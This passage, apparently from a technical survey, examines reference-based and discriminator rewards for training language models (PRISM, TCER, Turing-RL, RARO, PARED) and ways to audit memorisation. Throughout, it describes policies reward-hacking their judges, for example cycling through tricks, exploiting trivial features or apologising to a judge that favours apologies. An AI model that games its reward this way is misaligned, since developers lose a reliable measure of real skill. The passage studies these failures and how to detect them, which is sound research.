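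The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores can drift to extreme values. Fan and colleagues added a penalty that kept them near zero. They tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The penalty raised the best improvement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 2.8 points to more than 5. Without it, accuracy fell as N grew and eventually dropped below that of random selection. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark and still give its highest scores to bad answers when it has many to choose from.

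Fan and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO. As a control, they used a reward model with the same underlying language model but an untrained scoring layer.

| Policy and test | Before training | Untrained reward model | Web-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 26.8% | 39.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 42.3% | 42.8% | 43.7% |
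| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

Training the reward model on the web text added between 0.7 and 2.1 points over using the untrained reward model. For the smaller policy, the untrained reward model already produced most of the improvement. As in the experiments with spurious rewards, comparing the trained policy only with its starting point would have greatly overstated the reward's effect.

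### Near-misses and wrong answers

An edited near-miss keeps most of the correct reference but changes something essential. In the forum example from the previous section, "good idea, you'll lose the deposit anyway" scored 0.71 on single-word overlap despite giving the opposite advice, while the correct paraphrase, "don't do it, they'll keep your deposit", scored 0.14.

Suppose that "good idea, you'll lose the deposit anyway" is also a negative. A rollout with exactly those words now scores 0.71 − 1.00 = −0.29. The correct paraphrase shares one word in seven with each text, so it scores 0 and ranks higher. But "sure, do it, they'll keep your deposit" also scores 0. The negative penalises only one wording of the bad advice, because word overlap doesn't detect the same advice in other words. Near-misses therefore need a similarity score that distinguishes them from the right reference.

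Edits can also introduce differences unrelated to content, such as length. If every near-miss is longer than its original, the policy can raise its margin by writing shorter texts, regardless of what they say. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer short texts and ignore the content.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tried to avoid these marks when they built a benchmark for judging AI agents that use tools. They took high-scoring records of an agent's work and made small edits to the agent's text, leaving the tool calls and results unchanged. Each edit was meant to introduce one fault, such as following a constraint that the user had since withdrawn. They also took length into account when pairing good and bad records. About 70% of the records were unedited attempts by various models.

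Several judge models scored each record, and the researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous after a second review. A separate check then had to confirm which record in each pair was better. Two people who examined 291 pairs agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.71 and 0.86. The benchmark tests reward models and judges, so developers can borrow its method for making negatives, but it provides no evidence that training a policy on them works. A developer can also train a small classifier to separate negatives from references without seeing the prompts. If it succeeds, the negatives have some feature that identifies them without reference to the prompt.

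For short answers, a model's own mistakes can supply the near-misses. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, used them to label the individual steps of mathematical solutions. For each step, they measured how much it changed the log-probability that a language model gave to an answer a:

change(a) = log p(a | question, step) − log p(a | question).

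The step's score was the change in the right answer's log-probability minus the mean change for four wrong answers. This is a margin reward that uses the change in log-probability instead of similarity.

In an invented example, the right answer is 204 and a common wrong answer is 198. One step establishes that the answer is an even number between 190 and 210. It raises the probability of 204 from 0.10 to 0.40 and that of 198 from 0.05 to 0.20. Both log-probabilities rise by log 4, or 1.39, so the score is 0 with 198 as the only negative. Another step also raises 204 to 0.40 but lowers 198 to 0.025, so its score is 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08.

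The researchers labelled 80,000 solutions in this way and used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In the table, the AUC measures how well the model ranks correct steps above incorrect ones, and the last column shows accuracy when the model chose among eight solutions to each MATH-500 problem.

| Source of the labels | AUC | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
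| Right answer only | 0.419 | 41.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 40.8% |
| Both | 0.765 | 50.4% |

Without negatives, the labels were no better than noise at separating good steps from bad ones. A reward model trained on the contrastive labels outperformed one trained by the usual method, which completes the solution several times from each step and counts how often the answer is right. The usual method's AUC was almost as high, at 0.759, but its accuracy on MATH-500 was only 45.4%. The contrastive labels took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated tokens that the usual method needed.

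Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of the right-answer term to reward hacking, but they did not train a policy on any of these scores. They show that a rise in the right answer's probability is a poor indicator of whether a single step is correct, but they do not show how a policy would respond to the contrastive version.

### Later steps as negatives

A later step from the same solution makes a hard negative without any editing. It concerns the right problem, uses the right notation and may be true, but it doesn't follow from the steps so far. For example, the root of a quadratic equation might appear before the algebra that derives it.

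Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, used later steps as negatives in a training method called PRISM. Process reward models often approve plausible but incorrect steps, partly because most of the steps they learn from are correct (73.1% in PRM800K, a widely used dataset). PRISM trains the model to score a good next step higher than a bad one that follows the same partial solution. Existing labels provided about 26,000 such pairs, and adding later steps as negatives increased the total to about 220,000.

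Agrawal and colleagues thought other kinds of negatives were worse because steps from other problems are too easy to reject, artificial edits leave detectable traces, and mistakes written by a model need filtering or human checks.

The table gives error rates on PRMBench, which tests whether a model can recognise faulty steps.

| Training | Incorrect steps approved | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
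| Original reward model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, without later steps | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary loss, with later steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Later steps made little difference when the model learned to label each step separately. The large reduction came when PRISM combined them with pairwise comparison and ordered the pairs from easy to hard.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that approving bad answers does more damage than rejecting good ones. Suppose a fraction p of a policy's answers are right, and a scorer accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N selection approaches

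p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is 0.2, reducing f from 0.693 to 0.471 raises this limit from 26.5% to 34.7%. If the scorer never accepted a wrong answer, rejecting right ones would only slow the search. When it does accept wrong answers, rejecting right ones also lowers the limit. If PRISM's and the original model's error rates applied to whole answers, the limit would rise from 25.7% to 31.7%, so the extra rejections would remove some of the benefit.

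Agrawal and colleagues also used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against the original reward model and against PRISM. Training with PRISM gave a much higher score on GSM8K, 42.5% compared with 31.2%. On AMC it gave 9.6% compared with 3.6%, a difference of five problems if the set is the usual 83. The MATH-500 score was 1.6 points higher, scores on two other sets were slightly lower, and neither policy solved any AIME problems. The gain on GSM8K is encouraging, but the results don't show that better step scores reliably produce a better policy.

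### When a negative is also a good answer

A later step is sometimes a good next step. A capable student may skip the algebra and write the root, and PRISM would train the reward model to mark this down. Some of the additional correct steps that PRISM rejects may skip work in this way. Negatives that are actually acceptable answers are called false negatives.

They are also common among other items from the same source. If two threads ask about moving out early, our forum user may have given the same advice in both. Suppose one of the three negatives in the first example is such a reply, with a similarity to the specific answer of 0.50 instead of 0.20. The margin falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and the InfoNCE reward falls from −0.09 to −0.52, because at a temperature of 0.1 the nearest negative far outweighs the others. If a negative exactly duplicated the right reference, the InfoNCE reward would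 stay below log ½, or −0.69, for every rollout.

Removing duplicates is simple, but removing every negative that resembles the right reference would also discard the most useful ones. Whether to remove a negative depends on whether it would be a good answer to the prompt, which a person or judge model can check on a sample. PRISM drops pairs where the reward model scores the negative above the positive, as too difficult to learn from. This probably removes some false negatives, but it also removes the cases where the reward model is most wrong. Where checking is impractical, the margin reward or a higher InfoNCE temperature limits the damage from any one bad negative.

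### Contrast with a generalist model

The policy's own outputs can also serve as negatives. Another approach replaces stored negatives with a model that represents what a generic writer would say. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to long-form writing. Its method, TCER, fine-tunes a generalist model π_b on good writing to obtain a specialist π_s. The references therefore affect the reward mainly through the specialist's probabilities.

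The simplest reward of this kind is the specialist's confidence, meaning the average of log π_s over the tokens in a rollout. For a given context, a policy maximises it by always choosing the specialist's most likely token, so training favours predictable text. To separate what the specialist learned from what any model would expect, TCER starts from

π_s = π_b · (π_s / π_b),

and takes logarithms:

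log π_s = log π_b + log(π_s / π_b).

The first term is high for text that the generalist already finds likely. The log-ratio is positive when fine-tuning made a token more likely and zero when it made no difference. TCER keeps the confidence reward and adds a weighted log-ratio:

r = log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log(π_s / π_b).

The constant k sets the size of the correction, and λ controls how quickly it shrinks as the specialist becomes more certain. The table gives a worked example for three invented tokens, with k and λ both set to 1.

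| Token | π_s | π_b | Confidence | Log-ratio | TCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Characteristic of the specialist | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.61 | 1.39 | −0.50 |
| Very unlikely | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | 4.61 | −2.31 |

TCER reduces the predictable token's lead over the characteristic one from 1.50 to 0.39. The confidence term is still necessary because the log-ratio alone would give the highest reward to the token to which both models assign very low probability.

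The weight (1 − π_s)^λ reduces the reward for the specialist's stock phrases. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.95, its log-ratio is 0.64. Without the weight, the policy could receive that bonus each time it used one of these phrases. With λ = 1, the weight cuts the bonus to 0.03.

Wang, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a writing dataset and used the prompts from the other half for GRPO. They also added each prompt's stored text to its group of rollouts. TCER improved all nine writing scores over the plain confidence reward, by 0.1 to 3.2 points, with the largest gain in literature and the arts (from 64.6 to 67.8). Without the weight, seven of the nine scores were worse than with plain confidence. Removing the confidence term lowered all nine.

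The improvement was less consistent elsewhere. With TCER, two of the nine scores for DeepWriter-8B, an existing writing model, were 0.6 to 0.7 points lower than with plain confidence. A Qwen model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 48.9 to 50.2, although its MATH-500 score fell slightly. Language models judged all the writing, so some of the gains could reflect the judges' preferences.

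In a separate analysis, three language models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The sentences that TCER ranked highest included 35.8% of these picks, compared with 20.7% for plain confidence. This suggests that the correction shifts the reward in the intended direction, although the judges were again language models.

The contrast removes credit for what the generalist would have written anyway, but a source's habits also distinguish the specialist from the generalist. If every text in the fine-tuning data ended with the same emoji, that emoji would have a positive log-ratio and earn a bonus. Once the specialist gave the emoji a probability near 1, the weight would remove most of the bonus, but the confidence term would still favour the emoji. A passage the specialist had memorised would also score well, because its tokens would have probabilities near 1. Using different halves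 of the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning makes such recitation less likely, but both halves came from the same collection, so the split does not protect against learning the collection's habits.

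## Training a judge to tell outputs from references

TCER used a model of generic writing as its contrast. A developer can instead use the policy's current outputs. The developer trains a discriminator to tell these outputs from real references, and rewards the policy when the discriminator classifies its output as the source's. If the policy overuses an emoji or writes platitudes that our forum user never would, the discriminator can learn to detect those habits without anyone listing them in advance.

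### The adversarial objective

Ho and Ermon introduced this approach in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. Let D(x, y) be the probability the discriminator gives to y being a real reply to prompt x. The discriminator trains to raise

E_ref[log D(x, y)] + E_π[log(1 − D(x, y))],

where the first average runs over the references and the second over the policy's outputs. The policy then trains on a reward that rises with D, such as log D(x, y), and the two steps alternate.

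If p is the source's own distribution over replies, the best possible discriminator against a given policy is

D(x, y) = p(y|x) / (p(y|x) + π(y|x)).

When the policy matches the source, D is ½ everywhere and the reward stops favouring any output over another.

In an invented example, our forum user ends 30% of replies with an emoji, the policy ends 60% of its replies with one, and the two don't differ otherwise. D is then 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 for a reply with an emoji and 0.7/1.1 = 0.64 for a reply without one, so the policy learns to use fewer emojis. With a fixed discriminator, the policy would eventually stop using them. Retraining the discriminator corrects this, because against a policy that never uses emojis, D is 1 for replies with an emoji and 0.41 for the rest. A similarity reward that checked only for a matching emoji would be highest on average for a policy that never used one, since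 that matches 70% of the user's replies.

### Turing-RL

Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept the policy's side of this contest but used a fixed judge. Their method, Turing-RL, uses the 1-to-7 judge mentioned earlier, a large language model (Qwen3.5-397B-A17B) that reads the user's history, the conversation and both replies in random order. A score s of 1 means that the real reply is definitely the user's, 7 that the policy's reply is, and 4 that the judge cannot tell. The reward is

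r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

which runs from 0 to 0.67. To reach s, the judge marks each reply on whether it responds to a sensible point in the conversation, whether its aim is plausible for this user, and whether its style and length fit. It takes off marks for faults such as speaking as the wrong person or sounding like an AI assistant.

As with other pairwise rewards, recalling the real reply does not maximise the reward. An exact copy should score 4 and receive a reward of 0.5, while a different reply that the judge rates as slightly more convincing receives 0.67.

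The cap guards against the reward hacking that Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw in preliminary experiments. They don't describe the exploits, but some penalties in the judge's prompt may have been a response to them. One penalty applies to replies that rebut a claim nobody made, with phrases such as "the real issue is" or a string of sarcastic questions.

Suppose the judge gives scores of 4, 5, 5 and 7 to a group of four rollouts, the size used in these experiments. Without the cap, GRPO would give the last rollout an advantage of 1.61 and the two that scored 5 a slightly negative one, −0.23. With the cap, all three get 0.58. The policy no longer gains by moving from 5 to 7, but an exploit that lifts a reply from 2 to 5 still increases the reward by the full amount.

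The cap is also above the point where outputs are indistinguishable from references. A perfect simulator whose replies scored 3, 4 and 5 equally often would get an average reward of 0.5, while a policy that always scored 5 would get 0.67.

The experiments covered chat and Reddit. The chat data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and AI assistants. The policy had to write the person's next message. Of the 1,288 users, 128 were for testing only, 464 supplied the warm-up data and 696 supplied the reinforcement learning data. The Reddit data came from 14 communities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept two of them, r/tifu and r/worldnews, for testing and removed everyone in the test set from training.

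The policy, Qwen3-8B, therefore had to imitate people it had never trained on. Each prompt contained a few of the person's earlier conversations or threads and a short summary of their habits. Two baselines started from the same warmed-up model and used the same prompts. One used a similarity reward, and the other used the log-probability of the real reply as its reward.

### What the human tests found

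In a test, more than 300 people read a user's history and guessed which of two replies the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the model's reply, with each figure based on 600 choices. The test left out the log-probability baseline because it had done worse when a model was the judge.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
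| Turing reward | 0.57 | 0.50 |

On chat, the Turing reward beat both the similarity reward (p = 0.022) and the warm-up alone (p = 0.044). On Reddit, it beat the warm-up alone (p = 0.0095), but its difference from the similarity reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). People took 43% longer per question on Reddit, where they had more to read, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider the human results there less conclusive.

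Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated Turing-RL higher in both domains. It applied the same criteria as the training judge, so the comparison favoured Turing-RL, which was trained on them. Turing-RL was not trained to match the real replies, but it scored about as well on similarity to them as the baseline that was.

A reply drawn from the user's own distribution should win half the time, so the chat result of 0.57 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.62) is higher than perfect imitation would achieve. The policy seems to have become somewhat more convincing than the people it was imitating, even with the cap.

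One example from training suggests how this can happen. A user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant offered to explain the water cycle. The user's real next message was "is it safe to drink the rain". The policy wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge rated the policy's message higher for responding to the conversation but preferred the real one overall, mainly because this user writes in lower case and often omits question marks. The score was 3, which gave a reward of 0.33. If the policy had matched the user's style perfectly and its other marks had stayed the same, the score would have been 4 and the reward 0.5. The policy could have got the higher reward without coming any closer to what the user wanted to know.

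An ablation supports this. When the policy received only the summary of a user's habits, without the conversations behind it, it could still sound like the user and its Turing scores were comparable, but its similarity to the real replies was not.

### Training the critic along with the policy

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that trains the judge, called the critic, at the same time as the policy. The critic receives a question, an expert's answer and the policy's answer. It reasons about them, then either picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie.

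| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

These values are for mathematics. If the critic's best guess is right with probability q, guessing earns it q on average, so calling a tie earns more whenever q is below 0.55. As the policy approaches the expert, the critic can call more ties, and the policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a reward that depends on a near-random guess.

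The method starts from maximum likelihood, the aim of making the expert's answers as probable as possible. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Cai and colleagues ask which r would make this policy most likely to produce the expert's answers. The gradient for improving r is

(1/β) · (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over policy answers).

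The reward should therefore rise on the expert's answers and fall on the policy's, as in a margin with the policy's outputs as negatives. If r is the probability the critic assigns to an answer being the expert's, following this gradient amounts to rewarding the critic for correct labels. The derivation applies to a critic that sees one answer at a time, and pairs and ties were practical additions.

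Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the expert answers came from GPT-5. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, and they used only the final answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Countdown and DeepMath and, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

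| Training | Countdown (1.5B model) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Program that checks answers | 57.7 | 66.2 | n/a |

RARO did better than every method that lacked a checking program, and on Countdown it came close to the method that used one. The poetry result depends on GPT-5, which wrote the prompts and then judged how well the poems followed them.

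Training was stable only with several safeguards. Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Removed | Accuracy | What the safeguard did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3 | n/a |
| Store of past answers | 35.4 | Kept the critic from forgetting old tricks |
| Critic's reasoning | 35.9 | Kept the critic from calling everything a tie |
| Comparison in pairs | 36.9 | Made the policy's reward less noisy |
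| Tie option | 38.6 | Gave steady rewards when the critic was unsure |
| One model in both roles | 39.4 | Saved memory and may have helped the roles share knowledge |

The standard deviations are about 1.9 points, so the last two differences could be chance. The store of past answers mattered most. Half of the critic's training pairs came from it and half from the current policy. Without the store, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to each once the critic could no longer recognise it. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labelled every pair a tie.

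Training the critic made each step 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath than with the checking program. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic's verdicts weren't useful until it had learned to tell the model's answers from the reference answers.

### What the discriminator is able to see

RARO's critic reads the whole answer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, whose discriminator uses only eight numbers per response: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the response's length, and the proportions of several topics. PARED fits a logistic regression to these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and uses log D as the reward.

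Two responses with the same eight feature values get the same reward, however else they differ. The choice of features therefore determines which shortcuts the model can still use to earn reward. If a discriminator for our forum user used only length and emoji count, a platitude of the right length with the right number of emojis would pass. If its features covered topics but not opinions, "good idea, you'll lose the deposit anyway" would score as well as "bad idea, you'll lose the deposit".

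The references in the main experiment were responses that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. On held-out prompts, the discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's responses from GPT-OSS-20B's with AUCs of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. They were much less useful for choosing among GPT-OSS-20B's own responses. The response they scored highest out of 16 beat a random alternative 54.1% of the time for adults, which could be chance, and 62.7% of the time for children. Wiliński and colleagues point out that telling two models' responses apart is a different task from ranking one model's responses, and that the 16 responses were often similar.

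The discriminator was more useful as a reward for reinforcement learning. The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained model's responses to those of the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, excluding ties.

| Training with 4,000 references | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |
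| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% |
| The two scores as the reward, without fine-tuning | 72.4% |

After fine-tuning, training directly on the two scores made the model worse, while training with a discriminator that was given the same scores improved it. Wiliński and colleagues take this as support for learning how the features occur in the references instead of maximising the scores. The discriminator had no advantage when the model was not fine-tuned first.

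Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the features doesn't prevent reward hacking, and they identified a shortcut involving length. But the restriction makes such a shortcut easier to trace, because each feature's contribution to the reward is visible.

### Resemblance without quality

A discriminator that reads the whole text can tell outputs from references by trivial features. Suppose every poem by the policy has a title in capitals, and no reference does. The discriminator can then classify every poem correctly from its title alone, so training gives it no pressure to learn anything about poetry. A bad poem with an ordinary title gets a higher reward than a good one with a title in capitals. Once the policy changes its titles, a retrained discriminator has to rely on another feature, which may be just as trivial.

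This matters more when the aim is to teach a general skill than when it is to imitate a source, because the reward measures how closely outputs resemble the references. Quality affects the reward only where it helps the judge tell outputs from references.

A developer can test whether the discriminator has learned only to spot the policy's habits by having it choose among the policy's own outputs. These all share the habits, so such a discriminator would choose badly. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which RARO's critic compared the policy's answers two at a time. With 16 answers per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic could evidently recognise better mathematics, though some of this ability may have come from the underlying language model rather than the adversarial training. On poetry, the win rate against published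 poems stayed at 25.0% and GPT-5's separate rating of the poems rose only slightly, from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100, so there is much less evidence that the critic had learned what makes a good poem.

One possible remedy is a third class of training examples, made up of real but poor texts. The discriminator sorts texts into good real ones, poor real ones and generated ones, and the reward is the probability of the first class. With equal numbers in each class, the best discriminator gives

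D_good = p_good / (p_good + p_poor + π),

where p_good and p_poor are the distributions of good and poor real texts. Suppose that no real poem has a title in capitals, that 20% of the good ones and 80% of the poor ones contain a cliché, and that all the policy's poems still have titles in capitals. (These figures are invented.)

| Poem | Reward with two classes | Reward with three classes |
|---|---|---|
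| Title in capitals | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary title, with a cliché | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary title, no cliché | 1 | 0.8 |

A policy can get full reward from a two-class discriminator by changing only the title. If there is a third class, the title no longer separates good from poor, so the discriminator also has to learn about clichés. A two-class discriminator might learn about them after the policy had changed its titles, but only if the discriminator kept training.

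Someone has to decide which texts are poor, and those texts must resemble the good ones in everything except quality. If the good poems came from a magazine and the poor ones from a forum, the discriminator could learn to recognise the magazine's layout, much as Zech and colleagues' classifier recognised hospitals.

Another remedy is to use machine-written text for both classes. Wiliński and colleagues describe a method by Sun and van der Schaar in which the discriminator compares a model's outputs before and after supervised fine-tuning. Signs of machine writing then do little to distinguish the classes, although habits the model learned from the references still do. Where a program can check answers, the reward can combine the program's result with the discriminator's, as in VARL, which Wiliński and colleagues also discuss.

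### Fixed and co-trained judges

A fixed judge applies the same standard throughout training, so scores from different stages are comparable. However, any weakness in the judge also remains exploitable throughout training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may learn to exploit their judge's weaknesses. The cap limits how much a single reply can gain from this, and the human tests provide an external check.

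A co-trained judge can learn to recognise an exploit once the policy starts to use it. But the judge's standard changes during training, so the reward is a poor measure of progress. If the policy and the judge improve at the same rate, the policy's reward stays flat. RARO's rewards were steady on DeepMath while accuracy on validation problems rose. A developer needs another measure to decide when to stop training.

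The judge can also overcorrect, as in the emoji example, where it pushed a policy that had stopped using emojis back towards them. Keeping older outputs in the judge's training data reduces these swings. RARO drew half of the critic's pairs from its store of past answers, and PARED gives the initial data and recent responses equal weight when it refits the discriminator.

On poetry, RARO's rewards and validation score oscillated even with the store, though the validation score generally rose. The tie reward may have contributed. The critic received 0.5 for a tie on poetry, and its better guess between two poems should be right at least half the time, so it gained nothing by declaring a tie. Cai and colleagues compare the oscillation to that seen in image generators, whose discriminators can overfit to short-lived artefacts. In 2020, Karras and colleagues studied the training of such generators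 on limited data.

With a small reference set, a co-trained judge may memorise the references. After enough passes over our forum user's several hundred replies, a large critic could pick out the real reply in every pair, regardless of what the policy had written. All the rollouts in a group would then earn 0, and the policy would learn nothing. A discriminator that gives graded scores could do more harm, because it might score outputs highest when they resemble the memorised replies, which would bring back the incentive to recite them.

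There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with language models. Cai and colleagues had at least 40,000 references for each task and did not test whether the critic had memorised any. Wiliński and colleagues also tried training with only 500 references, and PARED still improved on fine-tuning (65.5% against 57.9%). But each of their discriminators has only 45 fitted parameters, too few to store many references, so this result is weak evidence about whether a critic with billions of parameters would memorise them.

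Using one model as both policy and critic creates another route to memorisation. The critic reads the expert's answer and may quote it in its reasoning, which training then reinforces in weights the policy shares. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that the model could memorise some of the quoted text. Such memorisation cannot explain RARO's scores, which come from held-out problems, but it could inflate the rewards during training.

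To detect a memorising judge, the developer can hold some references out of the judge's training and pair them with fresh outputs from the policy. If, for example, the judge picked out the real reply in 95% of pairs with references it trained on but 60% of pairs with held-out ones, it would have an item gap of its own, and most of its apparent skill would be recall. The developer can also split the references in two, train one judge on each half, and have each judge score the policy only on prompts from the other half, so that neither judge scores with references it trained on.

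A fixed judge cannot memorise references during the policy's training, but a large language model used as the judge may recognise real comments from its pretraining data, since old Reddit threads are public. The developer can check for this by running the partial-prompt test described earlier on the judge as well as the policy.

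## Testing whether the model learned the skill

Comparing a judge's performance on training and held-out references can show that it has memorised its training data. An audit of the policy starts with the same kind of comparison, using rewards that the developer can compute in an afternoon. Later tests need human raters, a second training run or access to the model's internals.

### Measure the two gaps

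In an invented run, the mean reward before training is 0.35 on every set of prompts.

| Prompts | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Unseen, same source | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Other sources | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The item gap is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35, and the source gap is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The remaining 0.05 of the gain transfers to other sources. So almost two-thirds of the gain on the training prompts does not transfer to new prompts by the same author or user.

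The gaps show where the policy improved but not why. An item gap of 0.35 could come from a policy that recites references or from one that has only become more reliable on familiar problems, as Chen and colleagues think theirs did. The source gap reflects both artefacts, such as emojis, and real knowledge of the source, such as our forum user's opinions.

The smallest figure is also the least certain. If gains vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% margin of error on the mean gain over n prompts is about

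1.96 · 0.30 / √n.

The margin of error is 0.08 with 50 prompts, so a measured transfer of 0.05 could easily be chance. With 500 prompts, the margin falls to 0.03. A gap is the difference between two means, so its margin is about 1.4 times as large when both sets have the same number of prompts.

Extra prompts don't make up for having few sources. Gains of 0.21, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 on five other sources average 0.05, but they give little reason to expect a gain of 0.05 on a sixth. The developer should look at each source separately before averaging.

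### Check quality without using the reward

Even the 0.05 may not come from skill. An exploit that works on every prompt, such as apologising to a judge that scores apologies highly, could add 0.05 to all three gains without changing either gap.

Only a measure that played no part in training can rule this out. If a program can check the answers, using one is the obvious choice. Otherwise, human raters can compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. The comparison should use prompts from sources not used in training, because the developer is claiming that the skill is general.

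In style imitation, a style score alone can miss a system's failure to write the requested content. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems that write in the manner of 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books. Each system received an author's name and a one-sentence summary to turn into a passage. One system, ASTRAPOP, uses rewards for style, content and fluency. Six authorship classifiers attributed 46.0% of its passages to the intended author, the second-best result, but its passages scored only 3.7 out of 100 for following the summary. Given a summary about a stranded group working together to survive, it produced an unrelated dialogue. ASTRAPOP was designed to rewrite existing paragraphs, so the short summaries may have put it at a disadvantage.

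A second judge may not be fully independent either. Four of the six classifiers were trained with EDITORS, the paper's method, which also produced the winning imitator. Two outside style models also ranked that imitator first, but they identified the correct author of real passages only 11.7% and 5.0% of the time, so their rankings add little evidence.

### Train again with shuffled references

A second training run can distinguish knowledge of the right answers from habits that would match any of the source's references, which the gaps cannot do. The developer keeps the same prompts, references and settings but randomly gives each prompt another prompt's reference, so that no skill connects a prompt to its new reference.

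This control follows a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels. Standard neural networks could still fit the labels, and must have memorised them, since the labels had nothing to do with the images.

Suppose the shuffled run, starting from the same model as before, gives these invented scores.

| Prompts and references | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
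| Training prompts, newly assigned references | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Training prompts, other mismatched references | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Unseen prompts, their true references | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The policy gained 0.10 against references it was never paired with. That gain must come from the source's style or from generic text. The remaining 0.20 of its gain on the assigned references is specific to the new pairings, so it is memorisation.

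In the last row, a policy trained on wrong pairings gained half as much on unseen prompts as the original run, which gained 0.20. Half of the original gain therefore did not require knowing which reference belonged to which prompt. The rest, which did, could be a general skill or knowledge of this particular source, and testing on other sources is needed to tell which.

The memorisation figure is harder to interpret for reinforcement learning than for image labels, because a policy must produce a reference before training can reinforce it. Suppose the policy produces 204 on 1% of attempts at the problem it belongs to, but on only 0.01% of attempts at an unrelated one. Over 400 rollouts at constant rates, the chance of at least one hit falls from 98% to 4%. A shuffled run with an exact-match reward may therefore show no memorisation even though the original run memorised a lot. Swapping answers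 only between similar problems reduces this difference. The difference also matters less with a graded reward, because partial matches earn some reward.

The opposite error is also possible. With no skill to learn, a policy can raise its reward only by memorising or by matching the source in general, so it may memorise more than it did with the true references. The 0.20 therefore measures how much this training set-up can make the policy memorise, and is not an amount to subtract from the original gain.

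The developer should shuffle once and keep the new pairs. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of image models, also tried reshuffling its random labels on every pass, and accuracy on them stayed at chance because there was nothing stable to learn. A run that reshuffles on every pass could be an additional control, since any gain would have to come from something other than memorised pairs.

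Nobody seems to have published a run of the shuffled-reference control with a reference-based reward. The most similar experiments use uninformative rewards, such as the run in which Shao and colleagues rewarded common wrong answers, although those answers were not random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses training on random rewards to probe what a model can already do, and its theoretical part covers the information that enters when someone selects a run. Selection can also let information into the shuffled-reference control, because a developer who trains several policies on shuffled references and keeps the one that scores best on the true references has used the true references to choose it.

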